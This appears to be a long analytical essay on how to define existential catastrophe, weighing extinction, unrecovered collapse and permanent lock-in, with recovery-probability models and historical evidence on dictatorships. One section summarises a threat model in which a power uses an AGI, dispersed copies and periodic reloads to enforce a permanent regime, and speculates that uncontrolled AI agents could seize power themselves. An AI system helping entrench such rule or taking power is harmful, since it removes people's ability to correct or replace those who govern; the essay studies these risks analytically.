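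Definitions of lesser disasters have a similar problem. One definition of global catastrophic risk sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. RAND observes that cancer already kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million. People who use this definition don't seem to think a global catastrophe happens every year. They apparently mean something new and sudden, but the threshold doesn't include those conditions.

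Estimates of risk depend heavily on whether the definition covers only extinction. In the tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the chance that it would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity at 12 per cent. The review's narrow question, "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?", also lowers the estimates. It concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly and that a natural pandemic is very unlikely to be the main cause of extinction. Both remain on its list of concerns largely because they could combine with other disasters or leave humanity less able to cope with them.

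Keeping to extinction alone is difficult, even after defining the question that way. The review credits Ord with an estimate of one in ten for "extinction from unaligned AI", but Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which in his usage also includes permanent collapse and dystopia. The review also cites a survey that asked AI researchers about "human extinction or an equivalently bad outcome". Neither source provides a figure for extinction alone, and the survey also requires respondents to judge which outcomes would be equally bad.

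### Catastrophes with survivors

Cotton-Barratt and Ord use a story they call Example A to show what an extinction definition leaves out. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and nobody can escape. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming is impossible for decades, and everyone dies.

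If existential catastrophe means extinction, the catastrophe in this story is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord agree that the eruption was bad, but they think the worst of the damage had happened thousands of years earlier, because once the regime was secure, something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. They want a definition under which the takeover is the existential catastrophe.

Their own wording might give that result, since it covers any event that *causes* the end of our descendants. A free civilization might have stored enough food to survive the ash, or settled other planets by then, in which case the takeover helped cause the extinction. But almost anything can be a distant cause of a disaster. Greaves, discussing a different definition, imagines someone helping a stranger across the road. The small delay affects which people are later born, which leads to a permanent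 totalitarian takeover a century later. It would be odd to call the help an existential catastrophe. She suggests that a definition could require the chain of causes to be predictable, or robust to small changes. The takeover in Example A might pass such a test, since a trapped and stagnant civilization was always likely to meet something it couldn't survive.

This rescue works only because the regime fails to prepare for the eruption. Suppose it stores decades of food, survives, and rules for as long as the universe can support life. Humanity then never goes extinct prematurely, so under the extinction definition there is no existential catastrophe, even though many more generations live under tyranny. The better a regime keeps its subjects alive, the less reason the definition gives to oppose it. An agency whose only task was to prevent extinction might even help such a regime into power.

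Greaves gives two further examples in which nobody rules the survivors. In one, a nuclear war or a pandemic leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, and advanced technology never returns. In the other, extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without making humanity die out any sooner. If 10 billion people would otherwise have been alive at any time, and only 50 million are, then 99.5 per cent of future lives are lost, compared with 100 per cent under extinction. To a total utilitarian, the two losses are nearly the same size, but a definition that covers only extinction excludes the first.

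But on some views, leaving out these cases is not a mistake. Cremer and Kemp say it is unclear why someone who values virtue, freedom or equality should abhor a long future without industry. A small farming society might have plenty of all three. People who agree may think it right to exclude permanent subsistence, but hardly anyone would think it right to exclude the regime in Example A.

The panda case from *Beyond Existential Risk*, in which an AI system takes power but keeps humans alive, is even harder to fit into an extinction definition. Our species and intelligent, sentient life both still exist, and the forecasting tournament's rules would probably count this as survival too, unless the AI kept only a few thousand people. Under those rules, 6,000 people would count as survival and 4,000 as extinction, though humanity would have lost control of its future just as completely in both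 cases.

A wider notion of "humanity" would not help either, because counting the AI as one of our successors would only add another survivor. RAND mentions views on which humanity continues only if people have the agency to undertake meaningful activities. On such views, humanity might have ended, because people no longer have any say in what happens to them. But "meaningful" is the kind of word that the extinction definition was supposed to avoid, and the people in the reserve would have good reason to dispute the claim that they no longer exist.

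### Extinctions that some people would not regret

An extinction definition can also include too much. Suppose that over the next century everyone freely decides not to have children. Machines look after the last generation, who live comfortably and die of old age. This would be an extinction under every version of the definition above, and a premature one by most standards, but it is much less obviously a catastrophe.

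On a person-affecting view, people who never exist lose nothing, so it is hard to find anyone this extinction has harmed. The last people may be lonely, but they chose their situation. These views vary, but someone who holds one could easily regard this ending as sad at most.

Rejecting total utilitarianism doesn't always lead to that conclusion. Cremer and Kemp note that someone can value humanity's continued existence for its own sake without wanting as many future people as possible. That person might think the childless century a terrible loss but care little whether the Earth has 10 billion inhabitants or 50 million. An extinction definition suits this outlook better than it suits total utilitarianism, because it draws the line between extinction and survival, where this person thinks the important difference lies.

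Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering raise a different doubt. The future might contain ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering. If both count equally, each such portion of the future is worth 10 minus 1, or 9, and losing it is bad. If suffering counts twenty times as much, the same portion is worth 10 minus 20, or −10, and preventing it is an improvement, even though the amounts of happiness and suffering are unchanged.

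Greaves notes that some people raise the objection from harm to animals on total utilitarian grounds, so it doesn't require an unusual view of value. Two total utilitarians could therefore share a theory of value and still disagree about whether extinction would be bad, because they have different factual beliefs, perhaps about how much animals suffer or whether our descendants would stop mistreating them.

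The extinction definition can also go wrong in this direction in Example A. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say the eruption was clearly bad, but they don't specify what life under the regime was like. If its subjects would have been better off never having been born, and nobody could ever escape, the eruption may have prevented thousands more years of misery. The definition would still count the eruption as an existential catastrophe, but not the regime's takeover, which caused the misery.

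These objections have less force when applied to the extinctions that people actually fear. A war, a plague or a hostile AI would kill billions of people against their will, which nearly every moral view condemns, including views that give no weight to future generations. But those views condemn the killing whether or not anyone survives. Someone concerned only with the victims will think a war that kills everyone is slightly worse than one that kills 99 per cent of humanity, since it has about 1 per cent more victims. Someone who also cares about all the generations that could have followed may think it incomparably worse. An extinction definition puts the two wars in different categories. People can apply it without deciding which view is right, but it is hard to justify drawing the line there without partly agreeing with the second view.

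### Does one concept have to cover every disaster?

A defender can accept that an extinction definition leaves out terrible things. The definition of murder leaves out torture, and that is not a reason to widen it. Cremer and Kemp say that extinction risks that threaten people across many value systems are generally easier to identify than wider existential risks that do so, and that some scholars may choose to limit themselves to extinction for that reason.

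In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of research directions for computer scientists, Critch and Krueger (2020) focus on human extinction instead of global catastrophes more broadly. They chose extinction for its "relative concreteness, and agreeability". They say that thinking about other future catastrophes from AI is morally compelling but involves a great deal of speculation, and that technical discussions go better when everyone has a definite and important outcome in mind. Because they specify the survival of the human species, they don't need to decide whether a conscious machine would count as a successor.

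This seems a reasonable way to organise research, and its drawbacks may be small. Critch and Krueger note that many principles for reducing existential risks also apply to global catastrophes in general, so work aimed at extinction can help to prevent other disasters. But a safeguard that only stopped AI systems from letting humanity die out would permit the reserve in the panda case. Researchers would notice this problem if they treated extinction as a convenient example of a bad outcome, but might miss it if they treated extinction as the full specification of what to prevent.

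The narrow definition works less well when people use it to choose between policies. Suppose a proposed world government would cut the chance of extinction this century from 5 per cent to 2 per cent but raise the chance of an inescapable tyranny from 1 per cent to 20 per cent. If existential risk means extinction risk, the proposal reduces it by more than half, and an official who had promised to minimize it would have to support the proposal.

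The defender will rightly reply that the official should also consider the risk of tyranny and not decide on that figure alone, but the official then needs a second category. Greaves considers a related complaint, that "existential" is an odd label for disasters in which everyone continues to exist. She has some sympathy with it, but thinks it shows only that the broader concept should ideally have another name. Whatever its name, people still need to say which disasters it covers. Extinction works well as one category among several, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord are happy to keep the term "extinction risk" for it.

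## What recovery means after a collapse

A definition based on recovery counts a catastrophe as existential if humanity never regains what it lost. Unlike a definition based on extinction, it covers a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild. It avoids openly evaluative words, and whether a civilization has rebuilt sounds like a question historians and engineers could answer.

To apply the definition, people have to decide what humanity must regain, how long it can take, and how likely recovery must be. Suppose 500 years after a pandemic the survivors' descendants have farms, walled towns and a few printing presses, but no electricity. Observers who agree about every detail of life there could still disagree about whether humanity has recovered, is recovering, or has failed to recover.

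### What humanity has to regain

A video by A Happier World, which summarizes part of the philosopher Will MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, describes several past recoveries. Europe's population took two centuries to recover from the Black Death, though the plague did little to hold back the continent's technology. The city of Rome's population fell dramatically in the fifth century and took about 1,400 years to recover, not passing its ancient peak until the 1930s. Its technology recovered much sooner, and by the 1930s the city had electric trams.

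After a collapse, humanity might regain its economic output, political institutions and values, but some could return without the others. *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, a research proposal, therefore calls the likelihood of recovery "underspecified".

The least demanding benchmark for recovery is having a civilization at all. Ord describes unrecoverable collapse as "a world without civilization". On an ordinary reading, humanity would avoid this by keeping or rebuilding farms and cities, even if it could never industrialize. But Ord would presumably still count a permanent inability to industrialize as an existential catastrophe, since he thinks that locking in even today's civilization could be one.

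A more demanding benchmark is present-day industry. A Happier World defines collapse as losing the ability to make most industrial and post-industrial technology, so recovery would mean regaining it. Researchers can work with this benchmark because they know roughly how long industry took to develop. But today's level is arbitrary. If our descendants rose far above it and then permanently fell back to it, they would meet the benchmark despite having lost most of their capabilities. Requiring people to regain whatever they had before the collapse would fix this, but a civilization that collapsed in 1700 would then count as recovered once it had windmills and sailing ships again, even if it could never advance further.

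Technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as near-maximal productivity and control over nature, sets a much higher standard for recovery. Humanity has never reached it, so strictly speaking we couldn't regain it. A collapse can only take away the prospect of reaching it. If recovery means regaining that prospect, the definition covers far more, because humanity could lose the prospect without a collapse.

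Seth Baum, a risk researcher, and colleagues instead borrow the idea of resilience from ecology. A clear lake can absorb some pollution, but too much turns it murky, and it may stay murky after the pollution stops. Similarly, they see a global catastrophe as a shock that civilization cannot absorb and that pushes it into a lasting, much worse state. This approach focuses on what survivors could do for themselves. Timothy Maher and Baum point out that survivors might live in small, isolated communities without global trade, and would have to rebuild on their own.

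Resilience doesn't supply a benchmark, though, since someone still has to say which functions civilization must keep. Sienicki and Sienicki also leave this choice to analysts, asking them to identify the functions they care about, measure how much of them a society has lost, and state how much it would have to restore, rather than set a universal threshold for collapse. They add that a recovered civilization doesn't have to reproduce today's institutions or technologies.

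| What humanity must have | Farming kingdoms that can never industrialize | Today's technology, with no further progress ever |
|---|---|---|
| Farms and cities | Recovered | Recovered |
| Present-day industry | Not recovered | Recovered |
| The prospect of technological maturity | Not recovered | Not recovered |
| A list of essential functions | Depends on the list | Depends on the list |

### Collapse, plateau and repeated collapse

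Bostrom divides permanent stagnation into three subclasses. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never gets it back. In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below technological maturity. In recurrent collapse, civilization falls and recovers in an endless cycle.

Only unrecovered collapse clearly fits the definition of a loss that humanity never recovers. A civilization that plateaus may never have lost anything it had. One that collapses repeatedly regains what it lost each time, so the definition would cover this case only if it required humanity to keep what it regains for a specified period.

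Bostrom doubts that any of these outcomes would come about easily. People would probably rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts an unrecovered collapse has to explain what would prevent rebuilding. Recurrent collapse needs an even more unusual cause, strong enough to bring down civilization every time but too weak to kill everyone, even though each new civilization could learn from the last one's failure. The longer the cycle continues, the more likely it is to end, either because humanity reaches technological maturity or because civilization is destroyed for good.

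Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated collapse and recovery in ten imagined futures, partly to study how often a civilization would be detectable from space. In the simulation, technology grows by a fixed amount each year while resources run down. A civilization collapses when its resources run out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses some of its technology, lies dormant for several decades, and starts again with part of its original resources. During the 1,000 years simulated, civilizations were active for about 38 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the scenario.

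The Ouroboros scenario shows how recurrent collapse can become unrecovered collapse. Ignoring random variation, technology starts at a level of 1 and reaches about 1.92 after 615 years, when resources run out. The collapse destroys 40 per cent of that technology. After 70 dormant years, the survivors have 35 per cent of the original resources, which last 215 years and raise technology only to 1.48 before the next collapse. Blanco and colleagues stop at 1,000 years, but continuing the same arithmetic gives further peaks of 1.21, 1.05 and 0.95, and from the last of these onward technology never regains its starting level.

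If each recovery restored 45 per cent of the original resources instead of 35, the peaks would settle just above 1, and the civilization would keep regaining its starting level. Blanco and colleagues found that the recovery fraction and the rate at which resources run down were the two settings that mattered most. But they chose these values to suit each story rather than measuring them. They also made every collapse end after a delay, so we can't use their results to estimate how likely it is that a civilization would never recover.

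### A simple model

Suppose a collapse leaves a group of survivors who have the same prospects in every century. In any given century they have a chance r of recovering and a chance e of dying out. If neither happens, they start the next century in the same position. Let P be the chance that they ever recover. Then

P = r + (1 − r − e) × P

because they can either recover this century or survive it unchanged and face the same odds again. Rearranging gives

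P = r / (r + e)

The following table keeps the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent per century and varies the chance of recovery.

| Chance of recovery per century | Chance of ever recovering | Chance of recovering within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 61% |
| 0.3% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.03% | 23% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 1% |

The chance of ever recovering falls smoothly from 91 per cent to 9 per cent, with no mathematical threshold at which a collapse becomes unrecoverable. An author could draw the line at 50 per cent, 10 per cent or 1 per cent. The deadline matters just as much. When the chance of recovery is 0.1 per cent per century, survivors have an even chance of recovering eventually but only a 9 per cent chance of doing so within 10,000 years.

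Whether a collapse is recoverable also depends on how likely the survivors are to die out. In the bottom row, suppose that good shelters reduced the chance of extinction from 0.1 per cent to 0.001 per cent per century. Even if the survivors were no better at rebuilding, their chance of ever recovering would rise from 9 per cent to 91 per cent. If they could never die out, any constant chance of recovery per century, however small, would make recovery certain eventually. Every collapse would then be recoverable unless the definition included a deadline.

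A definition must also say whether an existential catastrophe is a loss from which humanity never recovers or one from which it is unlikely to recover. Under the first version, nobody can be sure that a catastrophe has occurred while there are still survivors who might recover. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord avoids this problem by including collapses that leave "some remote chance of recovery". When a disaster such as climate change has delayed effects, he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, which could come long before the worst damage. Planners can use this version, but survivors with a 9 per cent chance of recovery might still recover. This difficulty led Cotton-Barratt and Ord to define existential catastrophe by lost expected value.

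Nobody would know the true value of r. Suppose we think it equally likely that r is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, with e still at 0.1 per cent. The chance of recovery is 91 per cent in the first case and 9 per cent in the second, so overall it is 50 per cent. Putting the average value of r into the formula would give about 83 per cent, which is far too optimistic.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failure to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that a collapse is permanent. It can still be evidence of permanence. If the survivors in this example were still alive but hadn't recovered after 10,000 years, the lower value of r would look more likely, and their chance of ever recovering would fall from 50 per cent to about 31 per cent. After 10,000 years, the definition might therefore apply to a collapse that it hadn't applied to at first, even though the survivors' circumstances hadn't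 changed.

### What the evidence suggests

There has never been a worldwide collapse, so any estimate of r has to come from smaller disasters or from the original development of civilization. According to A Happier World, no collapse in history has killed more than a fifth of the world's population. Hiroshima had a limited rail service within days of the atomic bombing in 1945, and its population returned to its earlier size within a decade. But Hiroshima could get help from the rest of Japan, whereas after a worldwide collapse there might be nobody to send engineers or spare parts.

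In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, Rodriguez (2022) considered a severe case in which the survivors' descendants go back to hunting and gathering. She drafted it in 2019 and 2020, and warned on publication that parts were probably substantially wrong. The paper's main value is that it sets out each step from historical evidence to a probability.

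Rodriguez expects farming to return quickly if the climate is suitable, because people in several regions developed it independently after the last ice age. Whether industry would return is harder to judge, because the industrial revolution happened only once. It may have required a rare combination of conditions, or other countries may have copied Britain before they could industrialize independently.

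Rodriguez estimates how long industrialization takes by imagining rerunning history many times, with a constant chance each year that the conditions for industry arise. If Britain industrialized about when we should have expected, the average wait after the beginning of agriculture is roughly 10,000 years. If an industrial revolution would have happened that early in only a tenth of histories, the average wait is about 90,000 years.

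Rodriguez then estimates that the remains of our civilization would make recovery between 3 and 90 times faster. Survivors could study old engines, melt down scrap metal and read books. She mentions about 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. The largest boost in her estimate, a factor of 5 to 10, comes from institutions and values that survive the collapse, and she calls this part very speculative. With these boosts included, she estimates that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years in the more hopeful case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic one.

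Finally, she compares these times with the risk that natural causes would kill everyone first. The genus *Homo* has survived for so long that its yearly risk of natural extinction is probably below one in 870,000. With that figure, she estimates the chance of recovery at between 97 and 99.99 per cent. The shorter record of *Homo sapiens* alone gives a weaker limit of one in 14,000 a year, which makes her estimates 32 to 99 per cent. Her results closely match the formula r / (r + e), where r is the yearly chance of recovery and e is the yearly risk of extinction. For example, a 10,000-year average wait and a yearly extinction risk of one in 14,000 give 14,000 / 24,000, or 58 per cent, as in her table.

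Both figures for extinction are upper limits, so they may make recovery look less likely than it is. But they cover only natural dangers, and survivors might also face dangers we had left them. By 2022, Rodriguez thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than when she wrote the draft, mainly because extreme global warming could last for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming much harder. In the model, r could stay very low for as long as the heat lasted.

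Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimated the time from hunting and gathering to modern industry by adding up three stages:

- **From hunting and gathering to settled farming:** about 2,000 years. One source is a review of early farming in the Near East. Another is radiocarbon evidence of how long prehistoric populations took to recover from declines, which was usually 100 to 500 years and at most 2,000.
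- **From early farming to a complex pre-industrial society:** about 2,500 years. This comes from a study of how 23 regions developed over time.
- **From a pre-industrial to an industrial society:** about 500 years. Jehn found no specific study of this stage and relied on the falling share of people who worked in agriculture.

The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. This is an estimate of how long a successful recovery might take under good conditions, not of how likely it is. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial levels is fairly likely if the collapse hasn't badly damaged the Earth, but is much less sure that people would industrialize again. The evidence is therefore reassuring if recovery only requires farms and cities, but less so if it also requires industry.

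Jehn and Rodriguez disagree about how hard it would be to restart farming. Jehn suspects that the chance of doing so is low, because modern humans lived for roughly 200,000 years without developing civilization. Rodriguez thinks the climate was the main obstacle. Jehn acknowledges that, if so, farming would be more likely to restart, but doubts that the climate will be as favourable in the coming centuries.

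Recovery may also depend on fuel. A Happier World warns that survivors would probably need coal to industrialize and that the easily accessible deposits are disappearing. One reader of Jehn's article argued that industrial society depended on these finite fuels from the start, so people might never be able to rebuild it without them. Rodriguez is more hopeful, because charcoal, water, wind and sunlight could provide much of the energy. Metals might even be easier to get than the first time, since we have already mined and refined them.

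Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, summarized its conclusion in a comment on A Happier World's video. He considers it unlikely that a collapse would lead to extinction or be unrecoverable, but says that neither can be ruled out. That seems a fair reading of the evidence if recovery means regaining industry within the next several thousand years. We have much less evidence about whether a rebuilt civilization would reach technological maturity, because ours hasn't reached it.

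### A billion years without progress

Once an author has chosen a benchmark, a deadline and a probability, Ada and Ben can apply the definition without consulting their values. But the choice of benchmark may already favour one of them. Cremer and Kemp, for example, object that a billion sustainable and equitable years would count as an existential catastrophe if people made no major technological progress.

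The objection applies most directly to technological maturity. If humanity only has to keep farms and cities, or present-day industry, the peaceful billion years may not count as a catastrophe. Blanco and colleagues include a similar society, the stable and egalitarian Golden Age, among their ten futures. Its technology improves by only a tenth in 1,000 years, but it gets a perfect score on their measure of continuous activity because they gave it no random disasters and resources that never run out. Bostrom would count it as plateauing if it continued that way for ever.

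Lower benchmarks can face the same objection, since a small farming society that Ben admired would fail the industrial benchmark. Even farming isn't a neutral requirement. Rodriguez notes the anthropologist James C. Scott's argument that most people in early agricultural civilizations had shorter and worse lives than hunter-gatherers. Someone who accepted this might wonder why a return to farming should count as recovery.

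Bostrom answers that technological capability is useful for many ends. A technologically mature civilization could use matter and energy much more efficiently than we do and reach resources far beyond Earth. It could use them to support enormous numbers of long and fulfilling lives, while people with other aims might use them to cure diseases, restore forests or protect works of art. On this view, missing the chance to reach technological maturity is a great loss even if nobody yet knows exactly what we should do with that capability.

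Ben has some reason to accept this. Rodriguez cites estimates that the Earth may become uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, so Ben's peaceful society might need advanced technology to survive much longer than that. Cremer and Kemp overstate the point in saying that Bostrom's scheme treats anything short of "the full exploitation of available matter" as failure. Technological maturity is a level of capability, and a civilization could reach it and still leave most of the universe alone.

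But the answer doesn't make technological maturity a neutral benchmark. Some people value restraint and may think a good society should refuse near-complete control over nature. They wouldn't want it even as an all-purpose resource, just as a monk who had taken a vow of poverty wouldn't want a fortune. The same capabilities would also serve tyrants and torturers, so their expected value depends on who is likely to use them. Even if capability is useful for almost every purpose, it doesn't follow that never gaining more of it would be nearly as bad as extinction. Ben could agree that better technology would be welcome and still think that his society had most of what mattered.

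The objection looks different if the definition counts only losses from which humanity *cannot* recover. If Ben's society keeps its libraries and laboratories and could resume technological progress whenever it liked, it still has the ability to reach technological maturity and has only chosen not to use it. The definition would then exclude the most sympathetic version of the case, but such a choice is unlikely to last a billion years. If each century brought just a one in a million chance that some group would resume progress, the chance that nobody did so in ten million centuries would be about 1 in 22,000.

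Rodriguez also argues that for survivors of a disaster to reject technology permanently, every group would have to agree and keep refusing the short-term benefits for as long as humanity lasted. She doubts that anyone could enforce this worldwide without advanced weapons and surveillance. A plateau that lasted a billion years would therefore probably need either a physical barrier to progress or a powerful authority to prevent it. A society under such an authority might be much less equitable than the one Cremer and Kemp imagine. This doesn't answer their objection, which is about whether such a future would be bad if it happened, but it does mean that most realistic plateaus would give people like Ben more reasons to worry.

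Belfield thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse for future progress than today's. Suppose the survivors of a collapse rebuild all our industry in 500 years under a brutal hereditary dictatorship. They would meet the industrial benchmark far sooner than Jehn estimates a return from hunting and gathering would take. A definition based only on regaining technology would count this as a success, even if their descendants could never remove the dictators.

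## Stable bad regimes and the test of permanence

A dictatorship can come to power without a collapse. Suppose one takes over the world in a nearly bloodless coup, keeps every factory and library open, and leaves nobody any way to remove it. Ord describes this sort of outcome as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Researchers who study collapse ask whether survivors can regain their numbers, industry or knowledge. People still have all of these after the coup, so by those benchmarks they have nothing to recover.

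Adding political freedom to the list of things humanity must regain requires a judgment that freedom was worth having. The coup also abolished border disputes, rival currencies and several monarchies, and presumably nobody would make recovery depend on getting those back. The addition also doesn't help in a world that was never free. If one king had conquered a planet of hereditary kingdoms in 1500 and founded a permanent dynasty, most of his subjects would have gone on living much as before. They would have lost only the chance of a better government later, and calling it better requires a view about how people should be governed.

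Writers on the subject use "lock-in" for a state in which institutions, values or a distribution of power have become effectively permanent. Whether a tyranny could last that long is a factual question.

### Why past tyrannies ended

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote a chapter on totalitarianism for a book about global catastrophic risks, and posted extracts on Econlib (2005). He thinks the best one can say of the main totalitarian regimes is that they didn't last. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich fell in under thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died. Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or whether this was just luck. If it is inherently short-lived, he says, it probably isn't a global catastrophic risk.

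Caplan argues that a regime lasts only if each generation of leaders believes in it as firmly as the last. But while free countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, and what they learn may weaken their belief. He therefore most fears movement towards a world government and technology that solves the problem of succession. In an extract he posted on Econlib in 2015, he suggests that a regime might use genetic tests to keep independent-minded people out of the ruling party, or breed loyal citizens in test tubes.

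Evidence about ordinary dictatorships seems at first to count against Caplan's emphasis. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue that most changes of leader create an opening for regime change, but that a leader's death in office doesn't. They studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that the regime survived through the following year in 87 per cent of these cases. Their summary for Good Authority adds that coups occurred in 6 per cent of the years in which a dictator died in office, compared with 32 per cent when autocrats left power in other ways.

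These figures are compatible with Caplan's argument because they measure whether a regime survives its leader's death, while he is interested in how much milder Stalin's and Mao's successors were. Both men died in office during the period and their parties kept power, so they count as stable cases. An 87 per cent survival rate also does not amount to permanence. If every death carried the same odds, a regime would have about a 25 per cent chance of surviving ten of them and about a one in a thousand chance of surviving fifty.

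### How a regime could outlast its founders

According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, war, resistance and failed succession plans have usually brought totalitarian states down. A regime that wanted to last indefinitely would have to deal with all three. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) gives the most detailed recent account of how it might do so.

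A world government could last indefinitely because it would have no foreign enemies. Rival states could also last indefinitely if technology made territory much easier to defend than to conquer. A tyranny might then hold its part of the world permanently without ruling the rest.

Resistance is harder to organise if the government can detect it early. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to help authoritarian governments search vast amounts of data for dissenters. Forethought describes a regime that wouldn't need to search, because its rulers could choose the preferences of the AI systems they built, and eventually those of human children, and so fill the world with beings who sincerely approved of them. MacAskill thinks such a population is much more likely than the kind often shown in fictional dystopias, which secretly hates its rulers.

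The rulers might not need successors, because medicine might stop them ageing or they might survive as software. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

An institution could also last without an immortal ruler. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make this argument in *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. As Forethought summarizes the argument, a dominant power could make a constitution permanent in four steps:

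1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It lets the AGI run the country, or builds all police and military robots to obey the constitution and to accept the AGI's rulings in disputes.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single attack can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that working copies still have the same goals after years of learning.

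MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about their constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

A regime doesn't need all this machinery at the start. A government that could hold on for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive event could therefore be a seizure of power that looks temporary, long before anyone has built an AGI to enforce it.

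*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI may not help dictators in the long run, because autonomous AI agents will develop in ways no regime can predict or control, threats and interrogation won't work on them, and automation will leave rulers with growing numbers of redundant, disaffected citizens. This mostly disputes the first of the four steps, which assumes that the rulers can give an AGI the goal they want. If they can't, their regime may well be less secure, but the AI systems that undermined it might take power themselves, and their rule could be just as hard to end.

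The published probabilities are rough and are for different outcomes. On Econlib (2008), Caplan quotes his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, but it counts any lasting settlement of values, institutions or resources as lock-in, whether good or bad.

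### Counting every lock-in

Defining lock-in doesn't seem to require evaluative words. *What is lock-in*, a survey of definitions, quotes one on which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Taken literally, this definition counts the tides as locked in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this by defining a feature as locked in when people go from notable uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run to much less. They don't require that nobody could change it. Forethought regards this as an advantage, because an all-powerful ruler could reform society at any time but might never want to.

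This suggests a value-neutral way to fix the recovery definition. Existential catastrophes would include extinction, unrecovered collapse and any event that locks in a society's basic institutions. Ada and Ben could both apply this definition, because neither would have to judge whether the institutions were good.

People might lock in things nearly everyone wants, which is a problem for the neutral repair. Two countries could build their armies and police to enforce a peace treaty the way a dictator might enforce a constitution, and Forethought expects that both sides would often welcome an agreement of this kind. A world government could make the abolition of slavery permanent in the same way. Under the neutral repair, lasting peace and the permanent end of slavery would both be existential catastrophes, and an agency responsible for preventing such catastrophes would have to keep slavery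 possible.

A defender could reply that an existential catastrophe, defined this way, needn't be bad. The definition would then pass the open-verdict test, but totals of existential risk would mean very little. Suppose forecasters gave permanent peace a 10 per cent chance and permanent tyranny a 2 per cent chance. The risk from lock-in would be 12 per cent, and a diplomatic breakthrough that doubled the chance of peace would raise it to 22 per cent.

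Abolition, unlike tyranny, leaves people freer by any sensible measure. But it also removes the slaveholder's freedom to own people. Most of us give that loss no weight because we think nobody should have such a freedom.

Describing the form of government more precisely won't help much either. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a dictator with permanently secure power could create anything from the worst possible society to the best. MacAskill expects bad results, partly because people who fight their way to supreme power are more likely than others to be sadists or psychopaths, and partly because a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument. Those are good reasons to fear dictatorship, but they are predictions about what dictators will do, and the neutral repair would still cover a benevolent dictator.

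The repair also puts mild losses in the same category as total ones. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1 per cent risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5 per cent worse at all times. If extinction is worth 0, forming the government leaves 95 per cent of the future's value, and refusing leaves an expected 99 per cent. Forming the government is the worse choice, but the loss it causes is hardly comparable to extinction. Caplan fears a more extreme version, in which exaggerated worries about doomsday lead countries to unite under a government that turns totalitarian.

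*Beyond Existential Risk* recommends that people "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur". This seems sensible, but following it requires deciding which lock-ins are negative.

### Letting moral agreement do the sorting

A more modest proposal is to count a lock-in only if it is unacceptable under nearly every moral view. Cremer and Kemp similarly suggest listing dystopias that we should avoid under most theories of value. One advantage of the proposal over a plain appeal to value is that a researcher could find out whether an arrangement is unacceptable under nearly every moral view without personally condemning it, much as a historian can report that a religion forbids pork.

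| What becomes permanent | Neutral repair | Rejection by nearly every moral view |
|---|---|---|
| Hereditary slavery | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| The abolition of slavery | Catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
| Peace between all countries | Catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
| A kindly dictatorship with contented subjects | Catastrophe | Unclear |
| Private ownership of star systems, sold by auction | Catastrophe | Unclear |

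The proposal handles the first three cases well. The dictatorship is harder because someone who cares only about happiness might have no complaint, while someone who values self-government might think humanity had lost most of what mattered. The auction comes from Forethought, which notes that whoever was richest at the time could hold those stars indefinitely if the stars were easy to defend. Libertarians and egalitarians would probably disagree about whether that was fair, and perhaps about how much it mattered.

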